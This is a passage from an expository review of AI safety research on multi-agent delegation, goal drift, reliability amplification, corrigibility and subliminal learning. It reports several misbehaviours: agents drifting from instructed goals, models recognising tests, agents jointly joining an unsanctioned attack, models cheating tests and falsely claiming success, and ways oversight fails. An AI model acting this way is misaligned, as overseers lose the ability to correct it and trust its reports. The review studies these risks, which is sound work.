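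To test the handoff condition, they measured how one model's errors grew with context on a real ledger task and how much a handoff hurt performance. From this they predicted that relays of five-step agents would start to outperform a single agent at a depth of 10 steps. The relays did better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, with success rates within 9 percentage points of the predictions. No run was shorter than 20 steps, so the predicted crossover at 10 steps is untested.

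This need not contradict He's result that extra layers only lose information, because the tasks differ. A research report may require thousands of findings to reach the top layer, whereas a ledger requires only a running balance and a few notes to reach the next agent. Delegation through summaries works best when a short summary contains enough for the next agent to do its work.

### Error growth in measured systems

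In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) report the largest controlled comparison, which tested 260 combinations of model, task set and architecture with the same tools and total computing budget. In the independent architecture, agents work separately and the system joins their outputs without comparing them. In the decentralised architecture, agents debate, and in the centralised one, an orchestrator assigns and reviews the work. The hybrid uses both debate and an orchestrator. The third column is calculated from the average success rates.

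| Architecture | Average success | Error rate relative to a single agent | Reported error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The figure of 17.2 for independent agents estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents produce. Kim and colleagues put the increase in failed tasks at only 1.1 to 1.3 times, not 17. Once they control for other properties of the systems, error amplification has no significant effect on success.

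A simple bound also shows that 17.2 cannot be a ratio of failure rates. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control (2026)* considers n agents with separate subtasks and independent errors, where any uncaught error spoils the result. The chance of failure is then at most n times that of one agent. The main experiments used at most four agents, so the ratio could be at most 4. If a central reviewer catches a fraction d of the errors, the bound on the ratio falls to n(1−d).

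The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Centralised teams did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents can study different sources in parallel. On a planning task in which each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Teams rarely helped on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The study's strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may exceed that success rate on many more tasks.

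According to He's count, 58% of the 1,642 labelled multi-agent runs in the MAST data had a specification failure, 53% had misalignment between agents, and 55% had a verification failure. Many runs had more than one kind. Verification failures were about as common as the other two kinds, which is a problem for any design that relies on checks to correct other errors.

Errors can also shrink along a chain. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had two or three models answer a question in turn, each seeing the question and all earlier answers. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for unsupported or false claims, with higher scores meaning more of them. In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.42 to 0.27. Across all chains, agents corrected or weakened 55% of the claims they received and made 7% worse. But the agents also deleted or wrongly corrected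 15%, and accuracy in the three-model chains fell from 78.9% to 76.9%.

The order of the models probably explains part of this improvement. GPT-5.3's average score equals the first agents' average, and LLaMA-3-70B's equals the third agents' average, so the models seem to have always answered in the same order. The later scores may therefore be lower partly because LLaMA makes fewer unsupported claims. When one model revised its own answer, the score fell only from 0.42 to 0.37. Every agent could also reread the original question, whereas a subordinate in a hierarchy may see only its manager's version of it.

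None of these studies tests a deep hierarchy. Kim and colleagues' centralised teams have one layer below the orchestrator, and Jamshidi and colleagues' main results cover at most three agents in a row. In He's study of 7,244 logged sessions of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, 7.8% of sessions used subagents, and no subagent delegated further.

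## Whether errors in intent and values can be corrected like errors in a code

An agent can do the wrong task well. Voting and checking deal with errors of execution, where someone can say what the right output would have been. Coding theory takes the message as given, whether or not it was the right one to send. Its methods apply to an agent's goals only to the extent that goals resemble coded messages.

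### What a code needs

A code has a fixed set of valid messages, such as 000 and 111, so any other pattern reveals an error, but there is no such list for goals. If the instruction "reduce customer complaints" becomes "reduce the number of complaints on file", the new goal is as coherent as the old one, so nothing in it reveals the change. The person giving the instruction can add some redundancy by explaining its purpose. A subordinate who knows that the company wants happier customers can notice that hiding the complaints form does not help.

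The decoder picks the valid message nearest to what arrived, which works because small errors are more likely than large ones. In instructions, however, a small change in wording can greatly change the meaning. Dropping the word "not" reverses an order, while rewording the whole order may preserve its meaning.

Checks on an agent's intent and values have to work without the correct answer being known in advance, as parity checks do. An overseer can compare several agents' accounts of what they are trying to do, but agreement does not show that the accounts are true. Unlike a qubit, an agent may also recognise the test and give the expected answer.

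Correcting errors also requires a decoder, which here must decide which of two conflicting goals is the intended one. An ordinary computer decodes quantum codes almost without error, but an AI agent that decodes goals may have the same fault in its own goals. No code can correct faults that affect every copy in the same way, which is a danger when all the agents run on one model.

Goals come closest to meeting these conditions when someone has kept a written copy of the original, because agents can then compare their current goal with it directly.

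### Garbled on the way or wrong at the source

In the earlier example of 20 managers who each have a 5% chance of switching to the wrong reading, the last one is wrong 44% of the time, because each inherits the errors of those above. If every manager instead works from the original instruction and still misreads it 5% of the time, the last manager is wrong only 5% of the time, however long the chain is. That is slightly better than the 5.9% error left by a vote among three superiors, and it takes much less work.

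Keeping the original request does not help if the request is wrong. A code preserves a mistaken message as well as a correct one, so if the person at the top asks for the wrong thing 10% of the time, every agent will work on the wrong thing 10% of the time even with flawless transmission. The correction has to come from outside the message, for instance from a person who sees the first results and changes the request.

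It can be hard to tell from an agent's behaviour which of these cases has occurred. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents in a simulated emergency room to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, then pressed them to go by the severity of each patient's condition instead. Their drift score counts treating the sickest patients first as straying from the goal. Many people would say the instruction was wrong and the agent had corrected it.

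### Agents that have the original and still drift

Experiments on goal drift test whether agents keep pursuing a goal that remains in their instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a portfolio in a stock-trading simulation. The system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the conversation, told the agent either to maximise profits or minimise carbon emissions. Emails and news articles then argued for the opposite goal without ordering the agent to change.

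The drift score measures how much the share of its budget that an agent spends on stocks matching its goal falls, compared with a run without pressure. When the prompt merely stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Drift fell significantly in every case when the prompt also called the stated goal the agent's only goal and told it to ignore the other one. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but all four models drifted to some extent.

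When Menon and colleagues repeated the test, the newer models all showed essentially no drift over 30 steps, while the older GPT-4o-mini did drift. The researchers then let the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually seemed to identify the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

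In a harder version, the agent had to minimise emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profits. GPT-4o-mini ran the emissions phase and ten further steps before another model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the other models put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited.

The original goal was in the system prompt throughout, so keeping it there corrects drift only if the agent gives it more weight than the record of what earlier agents did. This matters for delegation because agents often take over half-finished work. The effect depends on the task, however, and in the emergency room most models recovered fully after taking over, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. Menon and colleagues ran each setting only five or ten times, and their agents always chose between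 just two goals.

### Voting when some agents may be malicious

In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed reliability amplification, a procedure that applies the idea of redundant computation to agents' intentions. He wanted to build strong agents by combining many weaker ones, which he called capability amplification. If ten agents each have a 1% chance of being malicious, and one malicious agent is enough to spoil their joint result, the combination fails almost 10% of the time. After a few rounds of combining, failure is nearly certain unless another step restores reliability.

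Christiano assumes that each agent is aligned with probability 1−ε and an adversary with probability ε. The procedure draws three agents, lets them talk, and has each propose an action. Each agent then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the procedure picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

Two or more of the three agents are malicious with a probability of about 3ε², and exactly one is malicious with a probability of about 3ε. If one is malicious, choosing a proposal at random picks the malicious one a third of the time, so the total risk is still ε. The procedure therefore reduces the risk only if the two aligned agents are better than chance at recognising each other or at recognising good actions. With ε at 1%, the risk falls to about 0.3% if they let the bad proposal through 10% of the time. In the best case they never let it through, and the risk falls from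 ε to order ε², or about 0.03%.

Redundant computation normally relies on all the correct copies giving the same answer. Christiano gives an example where they do not, with 99 good answers, 1 bad one, and agents that each pick one of the 100 at random. If agents with different good answers cannot agree on one of them, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the rest, and no procedure can reduce the error below 1%.

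Agreement is harder still when the agents must make a series of decisions. Each agent may have a plan that only it knows how to finish, so if the group takes the first step of one agent's plan, it depends on that agent for the rest. Christiano's solution requires the agents to develop a shared plan that any of them can continue.

The agents also need roughly equal abilities. If the malicious agent is much smarter than the other two, it may win the discussion despite being outnumbered. With three agents, the chance that at least one is malicious is about 3ε, so if a malicious agent always wins the vote, using three agents instead of one roughly triples the risk. Debating and criticising proposals also leaves each agent less time to think about its own proposal.

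Repeated rounds of combining and voting can succeed only if voting lowers the risk by more than combining raises it. Suppose combining agents multiplies the risk ε by 10 and voting achieves its best case, which turns a risk p into 3p². One round then turns ε into 3(10ε)², or 300ε², which is lower than ε only if ε is below 1/300. This limit is a threshold of the same kind as von Neumann's.

If voting only divides the risk by a constant factor R, the question becomes one of cost. Let each vote reduce capability by Δ, while each combination increases capability by Δ′ and multiplies the risk by R′. Christiano's condition for progress is

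Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

For example, suppose a combination adds five units of capability and multiplies the risk by 10, while a vote reduces capability by one unit and divides the risk by 3. About 2.1 votes then undo the added risk, leaving a net gain of about 2.9 units. Christiano considered it quite plausible, but far from certain, that real procedures could meet this condition.

A reader objected that agents may be very likely to fail on particular inputs, and that voting makes those cases worse. This problem also limits how far any vote can reduce error, and Christiano treats it separately as "security amplification". The reader also asked why an agent would turn malicious at random rather than in response to something it had read. If the cause is usually in the input, three agents given the same input are likely to turn malicious together.

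A group of agents can also go wrong when none of them is malicious. Threshold theorems assume a circuit that would compute the right function if all its gates were perfect. Nobody has shown that a hierarchy of well-meaning agents similarly produces a good result whenever each agent does its part well. If it doesn't, voting on the individual parts cannot correct the overall result.

### Corrigibility as a restoring step

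Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) describes another possible source of correction: the agents' own motives. A corrigible agent helps its overseers find out whether they built the right AI, correct their mistakes, stay informed and remain in control. Christiano claims that a sufficiently corrigible agent will tend to become more corrigible over time. He describes corrigibility as a broad basin of attraction, like a valley where a ball rolls back towards the bottom after a small push.

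He argues that an ordinary agent prefers to build successors that share its own preferences, so if these are a distorted version of the overseer's, the distortion persists or grows. A corrigible agent instead prefers to build successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it knows that the overseer would want a better approximation, so it works towards one.

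The corrigible agent can ask the overseer, whereas a majority gate cannot distinguish a right majority from a wrong one. If each generation removes a fifth of the distortion it inherits and adds one unit of its own, the distortion levels off at five units instead of growing by one unit every generation.

The basin does not protect against sudden large errors. If each generation has a 1% chance of landing outside the basin, the chance that the first 100 all stay inside is 37%. Christiano says the basin lets researchers treat failures as separate events and stop worrying about slight deviations, much as syndrome measurement does for quantum errors. Another method, such as reliability amplification, would still have to deal with the large errors. He concedes that corrigibility learned through training can itself fail on unfamiliar inputs, so it does not adequately protect against such failures.

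Christiano's argument also applies only to agents that act on the overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference to be able to switch the agent off. An agent that accepts correction only because this serves its own long-term values has no such basin, because even a slight difference between those values and the overseer's makes the two opponents.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, doubts that anyone should rely on learned corrigibility without a simple principle that people can formalise and check. He worries that an AI that seemed corrigible while less capable than humans might behave in extreme and unforeseen ways once it became more intelligent. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how an agent reasons, rather than being an explicit principle that the agent could later reconsider. He offers no formal argument for the basin and calls his account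 a simplification.

### Flaws that pass every test

Developers would keep an agent in the corrigibility basin by testing it, understanding what went wrong and fixing it. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (Gillen, 2025) argues that this process will quickly remove all the visible problems, then stop working before it reaches the most important ones.

He compares it to building a new type of cargo ship that can be tested only on a lake but must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests reveal leaks and drag but not how rusted bolts behave in a storm, so the builder has to estimate the stresses at sea and strengthen the parts in advance. For an AI, the storm might come after it has helped to run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. It might then discover that it does not endorse a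 habit that had kept its behaviour acceptable.

Gillen thinks training makes the problem worse. The easiest way to remove bad behaviour from a model is to train it on examples of that behaviour. The behaviour disappears, but developers cannot tell whether they have removed its cause or only taught the model to pass the test. Some errors in a quantum code also pass every check, but the code's designer can calculate exactly which ones and how rare they should be, which nobody can do for an AI's goals.

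Gillen accepts that better tests and better tools for looking inside models improve the odds a little, but he expects these gains to run out soon. He argues that training slowly under adversarial tests would not help much, because an agent at or above human level could recognise the tests. He thinks the iterative approach is almost certain to fail unless developers realise in time that they cannot find the remaining flaws, pause, and switch to designs whose beliefs and desires they can inspect.

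One commenter asked why an AI could not notice its motives beginning to change and warn its developers while it still wanted to help. Gillen agreed that this could happen but expected most such changes to be abrupt, since people usually notice all at once that they disagree with a habit. The commenter replied that people often take a long time to change a habit, and that those who lose their religion often do so in stages. Gillen agreed that religion was a decent comparison and that catching the process partway can sometimes work.

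It is hard to dispute that testing leaves behind the flaws it cannot detect, but Gillen's estimate of how many remain is much less certain. He arrived at it by imagining ways an AI could pass every test and fail later, a method he acknowledges can lead people to overestimate the risk.

### When the overseer is the one in error

A corrigible agent moves towards its overseer's preferences, so it inherits any mistakes in them. Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, points out that the overseer and the AI form a system whose values may be a distorted version of the overseer's true values. An overseer might give too much weight to a current ideology, refuse to hear arguments against it, or fail to recognise messages that an AI has optimised to persuade. Dai's point presupposes that people can be wrong about their own values, a claim that is disputed in philosophy.

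Dai argues that corrigibility would lead to a good outcome only if human values also had a basin of attraction, so that people correct their own mistakes over time. But if they have one, an AI that tries to learn human values directly could also start from a rough approximation, and corrigibility would lose much of its claimed advantage over that approach.

One reply was that the basin is probably wide in some directions and narrow in others. A system that examined values the way careful people do could use its current standards of good reasoning to find mistakes in its reasoning, including in those standards. If it started close enough, it could remove mistakes faster than it introduced them. Any restoring step must do the same, but nobody has measured either rate for moral reasoning. Dai answered that he doubted humanity would be careful enough, since by his generous estimate only about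 three people were working full-time on the relevant questions.

Another commenter argued that mistaken values are an existential problem only if they become permanent, and that corrigibility helps keep them open to change. Dai disagreed, arguing that an overseer who does not want to hear objections could use a perfectly obedient AI to make a mistake permanent. He added that people might be able to inspect the values an AI had learned and notice the problem.

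A third commenter suggested that there could be several stable outcomes. People correct the AI, and the AI shapes the society in which the next generation grows up. Changes that each seem reasonable at the time could therefore lead to different end points, some of which people today would reject.

### What the proofs cover

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a mathematical guarantee for corrigible agents that can create other agents. In the model, the agent can act, shut down, or wait for a human to approve or switch it off. It has five goals, in order of importance: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The weights on these goals are far enough apart that success at the task can never justify breaking a safety goal.

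If the agent has learned these goals imperfectly or plans imperfectly, the chance that it breaks a safety goal within T rounds is at most a multiple of its total error. This multiple includes the factor

1 + γ⁻¹ + γ⁻² + … + γ^−(T−1),

where γ is the weight that the agent gives to the next round relative to the current one. The theorem's conditions can hold only if γ is below 1/9. One of the margins that separate the weights is smaller than the fourth weight, but it has to exceed 2γ/(1−γ) times the sum of the weights, which is more than four times the fourth weight. At γ = 0.1, the factor is 11 for two rounds, 11,111 for five and about 1.1 billion for ten.

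This is an upper bound, so the real risk may be much lower. But it does not give a threshold, because the error it allows shrinks at least ninefold with every extra round. A threshold theorem would allow a fixed error rate for any number of rounds.

The theorem also assumes that every new agent inherits the five goals exactly, so it does not address drift between generations. Nayebi proves that if someone can alter the agents, no program can determine for every possible agent whether it will ever break a safety goal, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible. He also shows that a corrigible agent can still do more harm than good. The guarantee of a net benefit requires a vigilant human to switch the agent off whenever its plan is worse than doing nothing, so it depends on the overseer's judgement.

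*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) presents a method for modifying almost any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates. The agent chooses each action by predicting how well it would serve the goal if the agent could refuse all updates without losing anything by it. Because the prediction already assumes the agent can refuse, the agent gains nothing by actually resisting an update. The method also discourages the agent from deliberately modifying itself. It worked in simple grid worlds, and with language models when given as an instruction in the prompt. It makes correction possible, but a human still has to notice that a correction is needed.

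### Deviations that agents share

Agents with a common origin may go wrong in the same way. One possible route is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats and have it generate sequences of numbers. They remove everything except the numbers and train a "student" model on them. The student sometimes becomes more likely to name cats as its favourite animal, although no cat appears in the data, so a filter that looks for suspicious content cannot catch this.

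The effect seems to depend on how similar the models are. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) finds that the signal relies partly on features specific to each model and carries over less well between different models. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students sometimes pick up a related trait instead of the teacher's own.

The effect may be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared in open-weight models when they trained all the parameters. It occurred only with LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small add-on, and was strongest when the add-on was of intermediate size. It also depended on the prompt. In one case, training raised the share of answers naming wolves from 8.9% to 50.4% with the system prompt used in training, but only to 12.9% without a system prompt.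 Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI does not disclose its training method, so it is unclear whether the same explanation applies.

Researchers gave the teacher its trait on purpose in these experiments, and *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cautions that naturally occurring biases may behave differently. The effect also requires training on another model's output, so it is a risk when one generation of models produces training data for the next, but not when an agent only reads another agent's instructions.

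Agents can also deviate together while running. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the same unsanctioned attack, enough to win a majority vote.

Shared errors are especially dangerous if AI agents do the research meant to keep later agents safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which each generation of agents helps humans judge whether the next one is secretly pursuing goals of its own. The paper argues that the plan could fail even if no agent tries to sabotage it, because much of the work has no clear standard of success and humans make systematic errors in judging it. Training agents to win human approval then removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.

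Researchers who combine the results make further errors if they treat papers that rely on the same assumption as independent evidence. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share such assumptions. The agents may also invent the measures used to judge later research, and a flaw in a measure would then affect everything that researchers optimise for it.

Bowkis and colleagues argue their case without measuring how often such errors occur, though they cite signs of the problem in current models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. People can still catch many of these errors fairly easily. In most sciences, later experiments expose the mistakes that reviewers miss, but in this plan the next experiment may be the release of a misaligned agent.
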